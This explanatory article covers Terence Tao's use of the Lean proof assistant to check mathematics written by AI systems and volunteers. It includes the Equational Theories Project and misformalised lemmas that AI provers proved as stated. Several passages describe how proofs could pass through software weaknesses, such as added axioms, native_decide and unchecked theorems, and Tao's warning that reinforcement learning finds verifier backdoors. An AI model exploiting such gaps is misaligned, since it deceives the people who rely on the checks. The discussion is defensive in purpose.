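# Terence Tao on trusting formal statements when AI writes or checks proofs

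## What Lean checks, and why Tao wants it between AI and mathematics

Terence Tao, a mathematician and Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has been a prominent advocate of checking mathematics by computer since 2023. He promotes Lean, a proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it as code, and the program checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. Tao thinks Lean makes it possible to use work from unreliable contributors. In the June 2025 episode *Terence Tao* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described working with dozens of people he had never met, whose competence he could not judge, because Lean gave him "a certificate of trust" for what they sent.

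The view comes with a proviso. Someone competent has to read the formal statement, which is the theorem as it stands in Lean code. In January 2026, in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao reported that an AI system had proved an inequality other than the one he wanted, and he put this down to his own careless review of the formal version. (Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by AI.)

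### From code to certificate

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which human experts review. The proof usually consists of tactics, short commands that each construct part of the argument. One of them, `linarith`, tries to derive an inequality from others already available in the proof.

Human-readable Lean code leaves many details implicit. The numeral 3 might mean a natural number, an integer or a real number, and Lean treats these as different objects. Lean's elaborator fills in such details and translates the file into a much simpler language. The kernel, a small core program that applies the rules of logic, then checks the translated proof. In Lean's logic, a proof is an object and the statement is its type, much as 7 is an object of type "natural number". The kernel works out the proof object's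 type, and Lean accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement.

This design limits how much software people have to trust. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a handbook on the kernel, users don't have to trust tactics, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. The same is true of a proof written by a stranger or a language model, as long as the accompanying code does not tamper with Lean itself. Users do have to trust that the kernel's logic is consistent and that its programmers implemented it correctly. The kernel is small enough for outsiders to write independent versions and compare results. It can still contain errors, and *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes one that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026.

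The elaborator falls in between. If it garbles a proof, the kernel will almost certainly reject the result, so the error does no harm. But if it turns a definition or statement into something the user did not mean, the kernel checks the proof against that unintended meaning. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant recommends testing a definition by proving facts that should hold of it, but adds that complete certainty requires reading the elaborated expression itself.

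None of this machinery can check whether the statement means what its author intended. Lean's official reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks for the proof's validity. The strictest builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy. All of these checks, including the strictest, rely on a person to have gotten the statement right.

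### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helped draw Tao to Lean, gives a compact example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version takes two lines, one to import Mathlib and one that amounts to

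$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The statement compiles because it is grammatical and its types fit together, which is all Lean requires of a statement. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ with $n = 3$ gives $0 + 0 = 0$. Because of this counterexample, a proof of the statement could never compile.

Now suppose someone repairs the statement by requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive, but types $a < 0$ instead of $a > 0$. No natural number is below 0, so the condition never holds, and the statement is true because it covers no cases. A proof takes a line or so, and Lean accepts that proof just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem.

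The two slips are about equally easy to make, but their consequences are very different. A statement that claims too much is often false, so every attempt to prove it fails until somebody asks why. If it happens to be true, the intended theorem follows from it and no harm is done. A statement that claims too little can still be proved, perhaps faster than expected, and an impatient reader will take that speed as a good sign.

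A formal proof is only partial evidence that its statement is right. Buzzard discusses a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. He writes that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof would have failed if a faulty definition had left a genuine group off the list, because the theorem would have been false. But it would still compile if a loose definition had let extra groups onto the list, even though the theorem would then be weaker than claimed.

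A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper's theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so.

### Tao's own bug

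Tao was thinking about machine-checked papers long before he used Lean. According to Kevin Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), Tao predicted at a 2014 panel that mathematicians would one day write in a language that software could convert to formal code, and would get an error message when a step did not follow. But he expected Lean to take months to learn, and didn't try it until Buzzard persuaded him to. He announced on 9 October 2023 that he was starting.

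The test case was a ten-page paper of his own, *A Maclaurin Type Inequality* (2023). Take $n$ real numbers and let $s_k$ be the average of all products of $k$ of them, so that $s_1$ is the ordinary mean. For non-negative numbers, Maclaurin's classical inequality says that $s_1 \ge s_2^{1/2} \ge \dots \ge s_n^{1/n}$. Once negative numbers are allowed this breaks down. With equally many $+1$s and $-1$s, $s_1$ is 0 and $s_2$ is not. Tao proved a substitute, in which two consecutive averages control all the later ones:

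$$\frac{|s_\ell|^{1/\ell}}{\sqrt{\ell}} \;\le\; C \cdot \max\left( \frac{|s_k|^{1/k}}{\sqrt{k}},\; \frac{|s_{k+1}|^{1/(k+1)}}{\sqrt{k+1}} \right) \qquad (1 \le k < \ell \le n).$$

Two weeks into the formalization, Tao got stuck on page 6. The argument there used the quantity $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$. For $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, the denominator is 0, so the quantity is infinite and the bound is useless. In Lean, the problem appeared when `linarith` could not prove $0 < n - 3$ from the only available hypothesis, $n > 2$. On 24 October Tao announced "a small (but non-trivial) bug" in the paper. The revised paper handles small $n` with a cruder argument and has a footnote crediting Lean with finding the bug.

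Tao estimated that the repaired section took about an hour per line of proof. On finishing, Tao wrote that the whole job had taken perhaps a hundred hours over a month, roughly twenty times as long as writing the paper, and had turned up no further errors beyond very small typos. It also produced an explicit value for the constant, $C = 160e^7$ or about 175,000, whereas the printed theorem had established only that some constant exists.

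This is good evidence that formalization catches slips that a very strong mathematician misses in his own short paper. It doesn't show whether formalization catches wrong statements, because the theorem was true and the gap was in its proof. Tao had also written the theorem, the proof and the formal version himself, so a misunderstanding about what the statement should say was unlikely. Such misunderstandings are more likely when the work is divided.

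### Working on parts without understanding the whole

On 9 November 2023, Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which says that a set must be highly structured if adding its members in pairs produces unusually few different sums. They proved the version in which the set $A$ consists of binary strings added without carrying. If $A$ produces at most $K|A|$ sums, then $2K^{12}$ shifted copies of some subspace no larger than $A$ are enough to cover it.

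Tao's co-authors had little interest in learning Lean, so on 13 November he asked for volunteers. Hartnett says Yaël Dillies, then a doctoral student at Stockholm University, set up a blueprint within a day. A blueprint is a human-readable plan that splits a proof into lemmas, records how they depend on each other, and links each lemma to its Lean code. Tao cut the argument into pieces of about five lines, compared with the twenty-line proofs a paper might have, and let people claim them. Ben Watkins, in *Proof assistants (part 2)* (2025), puts the group at about thirty, including computer scientists and people who just liked puzzles. They finished in about three weeks.

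In a post of 19 November, while the project was still running, Tao was struck by how much "decoupling" Lean and a blueprint achieve together. Someone could prove a lemma without understanding the overall argument. A mathematician who understood the argument could work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean operates, and a Lean expert could improve the code without knowing the field. Contributors could prove the lemmas in any order, since they could assume ones that nobody had proved yet. Eight days later Tao added that writing and maintaining the blueprint mattered as much as the formalization.

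Later changes became easier too. Tao told Fridman that when another paper improved the exponent from 12 to 11, the team changed the number in the main theorem, recompiled, and found that about 90% of the code still worked. Lean marked the lines that failed, and the update took a day or two.

Contributors to such a project can rely on each other's lemmas without ever speaking, because they can see exactly what each lemma says. Errors in a lemma's statement also tend to surface. If it claims too much, whoever tries to prove it is likely to get stuck, and if it claims too little, whoever tries to use it will. Nothing else in the project uses the final theorem, so a version that claims too little causes no trouble there. In his closing remarks, Tao noted that he had written little of the code and that a mathematician could lead such work without much skill in Lean, although Hartnett reports that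 Tao thought the leader might need to know enough to state the lemmas.

### Lean as a filter on AI output

Before he used Lean, Tao took part in the Polymath projects, open collaborations that ran in blog comments from 2009. Their weak point was moderation, because a human had to check every contribution and more participants meant more mistakes. Tao's argument about AI builds on this experience. Language models add a large number of contributions that are not very reliable, and human checking was already the bottleneck.

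By 2024, according to Hartnett, Tao envisioned mathematicians breaking a suitable problem into thousands of small ones. AI would solve the easy majority and write its answers as formal proofs for Lean to check, and people would work on the rest. He tested mathematics on that scale with the Equational Theories Project, which Bolan, Breitner and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper of the same name.

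In the Fridman interview, Tao explained why AI output needs formal checking more than human output does. A bad human proof usually contains basic mistakes that a reader can spot quickly. An AI-generated proof can look "superficially flawless", because training has rewarded text that resembles correct text, and its errors may be ones that no human would make. An experienced reader's sense that something is off therefore no longer works as a quick first test. Errors also accumulate. In Tao's example, a proof of 20 steps with a 10% chance of error at each step is correct about one time in eight. Style has no effect on Lean's kernel, which checks every step equally strictly.

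He was much less optimistic about translating ordinary language into Lean, which he called "extremely hard". Small mistakes in informal mathematics do little harm because readers correct for them. In a formal language, a single wrong detail can make the result meaningless or give it a meaning the writer didn't intend, as the Fermat variants show.

By the time of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao's emphasis had shifted to volume. He said that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, that the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them, and that journals were reporting floods of AI-generated submissions. In systematic trials on Paul Erdős's open problems, AI tools had succeeded on perhaps 1% or 2%. At that rate, someone checking by hand would read fifty or a hundred attempts for each success. Models have improved a great deal since, but even with a higher success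 rate each attempt still needs checking, and there are now more of them. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have already been retracted over a sign error, Buzzard notes, and none of the three came with Lean code. This supports Tao's case only weakly, since more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code either.

Lean relieves only part of this bottleneck, because checking a proof in Lean can expose errors but does not show whether a correct proof is worth having. Tao does think Lean helps people judge that. He told Patel that because a formal proof specifies every step, a mathematician can take a giant machine-written proof, examine one lemma in isolation, and judge whether it is routine or contains the new idea.

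Tao said any such filter must have no backdoor that yields a certificate without a proof, because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind current models, is very good at finding backdoors. He was talking about backdoors in the proof assistant software, but a formal statement that is weaker than its author intended gives a model much the same opportunity, even when Lean works exactly as designed.

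## How the Equational Theories Project accepted proofs from anyone

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to answer 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions in algebra. Lean checked whatever volunteers and their computers sent in. More than fifty people with very different training contributed from several time zones. They finished on 14 April 2025.

### One question out of 22 million

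A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements of the set into an element of the set. The operation need not obey any rules, so any filled-in multiplication table defines a magma. An equational law is an equation that must hold whatever elements replace its variables. Commutativity, $x ◇ y = y ◇ x$, and associativity, $x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z$, are both laws. Law A implies law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B.

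Under the law $x = x ◇ y$, the operation always returns its left-hand input. This law implies associativity, because $x ◇ (y ◇ z)$ and $(x ◇ y) ◇ z$ both reduce to $x$. But it doesn't imply commutativity, because on the set $\{0, 1\}$ this operation gives $0 ◇ 1 = 0$ and $1 ◇ 0 = 1$. One such example is enough to disprove an implication, whereas proving one requires an argument that covers all magmas.

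The project covered every law that uses ◇ at most four times. There are 4,694 of these, not counting repeats that differ only in the names of the variables or the order of the two sides, and each might imply any of the others. About 37% of these possible implications are true. Most of the questions were easy to settle, but no algorithm can decide every question of this kind. The hardest was whether law 1729 implies law 817. It doesn't, and proving this took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

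Tao kept the entry requirements low on purpose. When a Lean user suggested building the project on a more abstract framework, Tao replied in *Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean* (2024) that someone with minimal training in mathematics or Lean should be able to contribute a small proof.

### From claimed task to merged proof

An organizer would post a task on GitHub, the site that hosted the project's code. A contributor claimed it by leaving a comment, and a script made sure only one person could hold the claim. The contributor then wrote the Lean code and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to the shared files. Scripts compiled the project with the new code and ran two more programs, lean4checker and lean4lean, on the result. A maintainer reviewed the request and merged it if they found no problems.

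The project also used two tools, lean4checker and lean4lean, because a file that compiles in Lean can still rely on a false theorem. As Lean works through a file, it stores accepted definitions and theorems in an environment, where later proofs can use them. The kernel should have checked everything there, but Lean gives users some freedom to add entries without a check. Someone could add a false theorem this way and then cite it in a proof that looks normal. lean4checker prevents this by running the contents of the environment through the kernel again. lean4lean rechecks them with a separately written checker, in case the kernel itself has a bug. Bolan and colleagues believe theirs was the first project to use lean4lean in this way.

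Someone could also cheat by declaring a new axiom. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and a false one can be used to prove anything, so the project allowed only a small set of trusted axioms. When Rute (2025) asked about this in *Checks for correctness*, the contributor David Renshaw pointed to the tag that marks a theorem as one of the project's results. The tag's code looks up which axioms the theorem depends on.

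The project banned the tactic `native_decide` for a similar reason. Suppose a contributor wants to show that a six-element magma satisfies a law in three variables, which means checking 216 cases. The kernel can check them, but slowly. `native_decide` is much faster because it compiles the check into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer, but the proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel. GasStationManager (2025) writes in *Automated verification of native_decide* that AI systems now use the tactic in their proofs, mostly harmlessly, but that there are known ways to prove a falsehood with it.

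Bolan and colleagues describe these measures as a precaution in case an AI tool submitted an "exploit"-based proof, which passes because of a weakness in the software, whether or not the theorem is true. In October 2024, in *Thoughts and impressions thread*, Tao (2024) invited participants to "red team" the project by thinking of ways a glitchy AI or mischievous human could compromise it.

Srinivas (2024), one of the maintainers, replied in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming Project vulnerabil...* by describing more ordinary dangers. Someone might set up the scripts wrongly or review code too hastily. A maintainer might merge a file that no other file imports, so the build would skip it and Lean would never check it. Some pull requests added more than 100,000 lines, and Srinivas could be sure only that the project included them and that they compiled.

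### Where the proofs came from

Computers found most of the answers. A brute-force search through all magmas with up to four elements took 165 hours of processor time. It produced 524 magmas that together refute about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

Contributors proved the true implications mainly with automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical methods. Tao calls them "good old fashioned AI" in a later blog post, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. Vampire, the one they used most, assumes that an implication fails and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. By the ninth day the project had settled 99.866% of the questions. Tao credited this progress largely to a run of Vampire.

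Vampire is a complicated program and may have bugs, so the project checked its proofs in Lean. Contributors wrote software that rebuilt each proof as Lean code.

Large language models contributed little to the project. They helped write its web tools and autocomplete Lean code. In one case ChatGPT guessed a complete set of rewriting rules for a law, and once contributors had verified the rules, they settled every implication from that law. Some participants had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the difficult implications the models added nothing useful to what people had already suggested. This was in 2024 and early 2025, and AI systems have since become far stronger.

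People had to handle most of the remaining hard cases. They had informal arguments for nearly all of them within about two months, but formalizing those arguments took until April. In the meantime, the Equational Theories Project listed results that had only informal arguments as "conjectured", and called a result "proven" only once Lean had verified it.

### Who wrote the statements

Contributors had very little freedom in what they stated. In the project's format, the claim that $x = x ◇ y$ (law 4) implies associativity (law 4512) looks like this:

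```
theorem Equation4_implies_Equation4512 (G : Type*) [Magma G]
    (h : Equation4 G) : Equation4512 G
```

In words, if law 4 holds in a magma G, then law 4512 holds in G too. A contributor can state a different implication by changing the numbers.

A custom command, `equation`, generates two definitions from each numbered law. `Equation4` is a property that a magma either has or lacks, and contributors used this form to prove or refute particular implications. `Law4` represents the same law as a pair of symbolic expressions, which is more convenient for general theorems about laws. The command also generates theorems that relate the two forms, so a reviewer doesn't have to compare them by eye for each law.

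To know what the project proved, a reader therefore has to understand the definition of a magma, the command and the list of laws, but does not have to read millions of separately written statements. Even a short list can contain errors. On the second day, Tao wrote that renumbering just eleven equations had caused many typos, and that he was glad to have fixed the numbering before the project grew.

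Bolan and colleagues do not say so, but this uniformity is probably the main reason misformalization (a formal statement that compiles but doesn't mean what its writer intended) was a small risk here. The project's method of counting results also helped. Renshaw (2024), in *Lean script for extracting current set of implications*, introduced a program that reads the results from the Lean theorems themselves. Suppose a contributor means to prove that law A implies law B, but mistakenly states and proves that A implies C. The program records that A implies C, which is true, and leaves the question about B open, so the mistake wastes some time but adds nothing false to the results.

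An error in the definition of a law would be worse, because it would affect every theorem about that law. But the laws are simpler to state than most research problems. Each is a single short equation with no conditions attached, so there is little to get wrong and a person can check it at a glance.

### What Lean left to other programs

Contributors formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications in Lean, under 3% of the 22 million total, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from these. Compiling 22 million separate theorems in Lean would have taken far too long.

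The programs used two principles. One is transitivity: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. It also gives refutations, since if A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C. The other is duality, which means that reversing every product in both laws leaves the answer unchanged. For example, $x = x ◇ y$ implies associativity. Reversing the products turns that law into $x = y ◇ x$ and leaves associativity the same, so $x = y ◇ x$ also implies associativity. In this way, Tsyrklevich (2024), in *Solving ~20% of all cases by brute force*, obtained 4.2 million implications from 15,230 in the project's first days.

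The principles are elementary, but nobody had formally verified the code that applied them. Goens (2024), in *multiple transitive closure computation scripts*, found three scripts that computed the transitive closure and asked whether the project could settle on one. There were also bookkeeping mistakes. On the seventh day, participants briefly believed that they had proved or conjectured 99.958% of the answers, when the true figure was around 95%. In November, a bug in Tsyrklevich's calculations made a side project on finite magmas look more complete than it was. Neither mistake made any Lean proof wrong, but both misled people about what the project had established.

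In *A final end-to-end theorem in Lean*, Breitner (2024) proposed a single theorem that would cover the entire result, with as few definitions as possible for a skeptic to read. It would include a proof that the list contained every law it should. Nobody finished it, and Srinivas recalled in Rute's thread that the incomplete version used `native_decide`. The abstract of the project's paper describes all the proofs as validated by Lean, which is accurate for the results that contributors formalized. For the other 97% of the answers, a reader also has to trust the programs that derived them.

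### What only people could check

In the paper's section on how far users can trust a proof assistant, Tao and his co-authors write that if a formal statement is flawed, or uses other definitions incorrectly, a verified proof of it is "mathematically meaningless". They see human review as the only protection. They add that some AI tools built into code editors may change statements and definitions as well as proofs, so a statement may change after someone has reviewed it.

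Much of this responsibility fell on the maintainers. They had to review the basic definitions and theorems, which required knowing both the mathematics and how to express it well in Lean. They also reviewed scripts, checked for tactics like `native_decide`, assigned tasks, helped contributors who were stuck and repaired the automation. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to that of a principal investigator on a large experiment.

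The project began with three maintainers and soon had four. The paper warns that a team this small can hamper review and let through design choices that are hard to undo. For instance, contributors developed their own theory of free magmas before realizing that Mathlib already had one, and by then they didn't think switching was worth the effort.

Relying on Lean can also make people less careful. In January 2025, three contributors found problems in the written argument for one of the last refutations while formalizing it in Lean. The problems were in the proof, not the statement, and some required real changes to the proof's structure. Tao explained that nobody had checked the proof closely by hand because everyone knew Lean would eventually check it. He also blamed his own write-up, which presented a complicated construction as a long series of adjustments to a simpler one instead of breaking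 it into lemmas.

Participants did get false proofs from badly written statements, in the input to an automated prover. They were trying to determine whether law 677 implies law 255 in finite magmas, which was still open when the paper appeared in December 2025. A useful fact about finite magmas is that right multiplication is injective (different elements give different results) exactly when it is surjective (every element occurs as a result). The paper uses this fact to illustrate the trap. If someone enters it into the prover Prover9 without spelling out where each "for all" belongs, the program reads it as

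$$\forall x, y, z, u, v: \quad (y ◇ x = z ◇ x \implies y = z) \iff \exists w,\; w ◇ u = v.$$

Setting $y = z$ makes the left side automatically true, so the right side has to hold for all $u$ and $v$, which makes right multiplication surjective. The left side must then hold for all $x$, $y$ and $z$ as well, which makes right multiplication injective. The formula therefore assumes both properties, when it was supposed to say only that each implies the other. Mistakes of this kind produced false proofs that law 677 implies law 255. To turn such a proof into a Lean theorem about all finite magmas, someone would have had to prove the faulty assumption first.

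## How a proved statement turned out to be the wrong one

The Equational Theories Project generated its formal statements from a list of short equations. In most mathematics, someone has to translate each statement into Lean separately, and AI systems have gradually taken over that work too.

In July 2024, people still translated problems into Lean by hand when the result mattered. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two AI systems solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, solved three of them, including one that only five contestants had solved. It had trained by trying to prove or disprove about a million problems, which a version of Google's Gemini language model had translated into Lean. For the contest,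 people translated the problems.

A bad translation does little harm in training, because the system can still try to prove or disprove a Lean statement that is false or differs from the original problem. In the contest, a bad translation could have led the system to solve the wrong problem.

Tao called the result "great work" and said it had shifted expectations of what AI could do. But he limited his conclusion to problems "that can be readily formalized" and noted that the system had needed a lot of computing power and "human assistance on the formalization side".

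### Forty-two minutes from claim to approval

By January 2026 Tao was using AI to write formal statements as well as proofs. He was working with Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and many volunteers on PrimeNumberTheorem+, an open Lean project on prime numbers. One part of the project aimed to prove that $L_n$, the smallest number divisible by every whole number from 1 to $n$, is not "highly abundant" once $n$ reaches $89{,}693^2$, or about 8 billion. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than the divisors of any smaller number.

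To prove this, one has to find a number $M$ that is smaller than $L_n$ but has a larger divisor sum. The argument takes three primes $q_1, q_2, q_3$ just below $n$, which all divide $L_n$, and three primes $p_1, p_2, p_3$ just above $\sqrt n$. It then replaces the factor $q_1q_2q_3$ in $L_n$ with the largest multiple of $4p_1p_2p_3$ below it. The result is $M$, and the proof needs to know that $M$ is only slightly smaller than $L_n$. The project's blueprint, Prime Number Theorem And ...'s *Tertiary explicit estimates*, has a lemma for this:

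$$1 - \frac{4p_1p_2p_3}{q_1q_2q_3} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{4\left(1 + 1/\log^3\sqrt n\right)^{12}}{n^{3/2}}.$$

The exponent comes from the sizes of the primes. The three $p$'s multiply to roughly $n^{3/2}$ and the three $q$'s to roughly $n^3$, so the fraction on the left is about $4/n^{3/2}$.

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated the lemma into Lean. Tao looked over the translation and accepted it because it compiled and "looked" right. But when Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down to a natural number. It computed 3/2 as 1, which turned $n^{3/2}$ into $n$. According to Tao, the statement contained several such divisions where he had intended division of real numbers.

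For $n = 10{,}000$, the denominator should have been 1,000,000, but the Lean code had 10,000. The formal lemma therefore allowed $M$ to fall short of $L_n$ by 100 times as much as intended. In the range relevant to the project, where $n$ is at least 8 billion, it allowed at least 89,693 times as much. The lemma was still provable because it was weaker than the intended one.

Tao (2026) offered the lemma in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* on the evening of 9 January, as a test of the project's new system for assigning tasks. Kontorovich claimed it at 22:19. AlphaProof had proved it by 22:38, and Tao approved the proof at 23:01. In between, the participants discussed whether the task had moved to the right column, whether to shorten AI-written proofs and how to label them, but nobody in the exchange mentioned what the lemma said. Kontorovich asked whether the project was still at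 the stage of "just let everything in if it compiles". Tao replied that his main concern was how long the whole project took to compile.

Somebody noticed the error within a day and submitted a correction. Tao approved it, which removed the wrong statement and AlphaProof's proof of it. He also opened a new task for the inequality he had wanted. He called the episode "only a minor speedbump" and still thought AI tools sped up the project overall.

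### What an AI prover may not notice

Tao explained that a human who formalizes a lemma may notice that it is strangely worded or suspiciously easy to prove, whereas an AI tool may not. Something similar happened on a larger scale twelve days later.

The project had a file of published theorems about primes, stated in Lean but mostly without proofs. On 21 January Pietro Monticone, a contributor, reported that Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, had proved eight of them. Tao replied that these results "should not be provable yet". Two did follow from a stronger theorem elsewhere in the project. The other six were theorems that a certain short interval always contains a prime, and Tao had stated them wrongly. The Lean definition takes an interval's starting point and length, but he had given it the starting point and endpoint.

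One of the six, which the project attributed to a 1976 paper by Schoenfeld, was supposed to guarantee a prime between $x(1 - 1/15697)$ and $x$. For $x = 15{,}697{,}000$, that is an interval of length 1,000 starting at 15,696,000. The interval in the Lean version had the same starting point but a length of 15,697,000, so it ended beyond 31 million. It is easy to prove that this longer interval contains a prime, because Bertrand's postulate, a nineteenth-century theorem already in Mathlib, guarantees one between any number above 1 and its double.

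Aristotle returned these proofs as ordinary successes. Tao noticed something was wrong because he knew how hard the real theorems were. That knowledge is harder to apply when AI does most of the proving. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported in June that AI was finishing almost every formalization task in the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network within hours. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for such tasks. If nearly everything is quick to prove, a quick proof no longer suggests that somebody misstated the lemma.

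AI provers are much better at exposing statements that claim too much, because they can try to disprove what they cannot prove. According to *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's system found four false exercises in a few chapters of Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis and gave a counterexample to each. It regularly did the same for PrimeNumberTheorem+. On 8 January it disproved the lemma just before the one with the wrong exponent, and Monticone found that the Lean version was missing a "1 /".

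Another disproof exposed a faulty definition. A published theorem says that the logarithmic integral $\mathrm{li}(x)$ exceeds the number of primes up to $x$, for $x$ between 2 and $10^{19}$. Tao had defined $\mathrm{li}(x)$ in Lean as the integral of $1/\log t$ from 0 to $x$. Mathematicians use a special limit to define this integral, because $1/\log t$ is infinite at $t = 1$. Without that limit the integral does not exist, and Mathlib gives such integrals the value 0. So $\mathrm{li}(2)$ was 0 in Lean, which is less than 1, the number of primes up to 2. Aristotle used this to disprove the theorem as stated in Lean.

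By 17 January such errors were common enough for Monticone to create a "misformalisation" label for the pull requests that fixed them. Tao's point about suspicious ease applies mainly to statements that are too weak. The same mistake can make a statement too weak or false, depending on where it occurs. In the blueprint's next lemma, $1/n^{3/2}$ is at most $\frac{1}{89693} \cdot \frac{1}{n}$. If Copilot had changed $n^{3/2}$ to $n$ there, the lemma would have been false, and a prover could have disproved it immediately.

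### Whether later work exposes the error

Tao also argued that somebody would eventually have noticed the wrong exponent when trying to apply the lemma. He therefore considered such errors "ultimately self-correcting", as long as the final theorems were stated correctly.

The blueprint's arithmetic supports him in this case. Near the end, the proof requires one product to be larger than another. Ignoring much smaller terms, the first is at least $1 + 3.367/n$ and the second is at most $1 + 3.01/n$. The lemma contributes a factor to the first product. That factor makes almost no difference with the correct exponent, but the wrong one reduces the lower bound by about $4.03/n$, to about $1 - 0.67/n$. The comparison then fails by a wide margin, and whoever was assembling the proof would have had to find out why. Bhavik Mehta, another contributor, had claimed the comparison step less than an hour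 before Kontorovich claimed the lemma, so the project probably would have discovered the problem soon.

This had just happened with another lemma in the same argument, as Tao and his collaborators recorded in *Update on tertiary estimate projects* (Tao, 2026). The lemma's statement, about choosing the large primes $q_1, q_2, q_3$, lacked a minus sign in an exponent. Kontorovich found the mistake on 8 January while using the statement to prove the next lemma. The volunteer who had claimed the faulty lemma had not started on it.

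But later work cannot expose an error in a result that nobody uses. On 12 January Kontorovich found a wrong exponent inside an integral, in a lemma from another part of the project that no other theorem cited. He found the error because he was working on that lemma himself, and he felt free to change it because nothing depended on it. The same is true of the final theorem, which Tao named as an exception, and of a lemma that a project publishes for others to use, at least until someone uses it.

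A less obvious gap concerns results that a project temporarily assumes. Lean lets contributors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. If such a result claims too much, using it will not expose the mistake, because a stronger assumption makes later proofs easier. On 23 January Aristotle used one listed but unproved theorem about primes in short intervals to prove another. Both assumed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed. Under the unproved theorem, an interval of length $1.6\sqrt x$ contained a prime. Tao checked this against a published survey and found that the length should have had an extra factor of $\log x$. At $x = 1{,}000{,}000$, the length should have been about 22,000, but the Lean version gave 1,600. He apologized for not having reviewed the AI-generated statements carefully enough.

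The theorem about $L_n$ also depends on an unproved assumption. Tao (2026), in *Personal log*, reported on 24 January that its proof was complete, conditional on a theorem of Pierre Dusart about primes in short intervals. The project had stated Dusart's theorem in Lean but was "very far" from being able to prove it there. If the Lean version stated that primes exist in shorter intervals than Dusart's theorem guarantees, the six primes would be easier to find and every later step would still compile. Lean records that the proof is incomplete, so nobody who checks would mistake the result for a finished one. But Tao's condition should be broader than he put it, because people need to check the statement of every result the proof assumes as well as the final theorem.

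### When the source is wrong

A Lean statement can also be wrong because it accurately reproduces an error in its source. After Monticone corrected the Lean version of Schoenfeld's theorem, Aristotle disproved the new version by showing that there are no primes from 2,010,752 to 2,010,880. Tao checked the original paper and found that the interval began at $x$. The website the project had relied on wrongly described it as ending at $x$, and the Lean code now matched the website. Tao said he would send in a correction, and counted the discovery as a benefit of formalization.

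What an author meant, what the author wrote, and the statement in the Lean code can therefore all differ. In the lemma about $L_n$, Tao wrote the inequality he meant, but the code did not match it. In two problems posed by Paul Erdős, the written text did not match what he meant. Checking the code against the text would not have revealed this, and nobody could ask Erdős, who had died in 1996.

Problem #124 is about sums of powers. Take the numbers 3, 4 and 7 and list their powers: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64, then 1, 7, 49. The question is which whole numbers one can make by adding entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. More generally, the problem allows any bases $d_1, \dots, d_r$ of 3 or more that satisfy

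$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1.$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1$. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors asked whether one can still make every sufficiently large number when the lists start later, for instance without the 1s, provided the bases have no common factor. When Erdős posed the problem again in two later collections, the lists included the 1s.

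Including the 1s makes the problem easy. By a known result called Brown's criterion, if an increasing list begins with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all earlier entries, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. For any entry $N$ in the combined list of powers, the powers of $d$ smaller than $N$ add up to at least $(N-1)/(d-1)$. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least $N - 1$, which is what the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the combined list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the criterion fails at the first entry. No sum of these gives 1, 2, 5 or 6, so one can only ask whether the sums reach all sufficiently large numbers, which is a much harder question.

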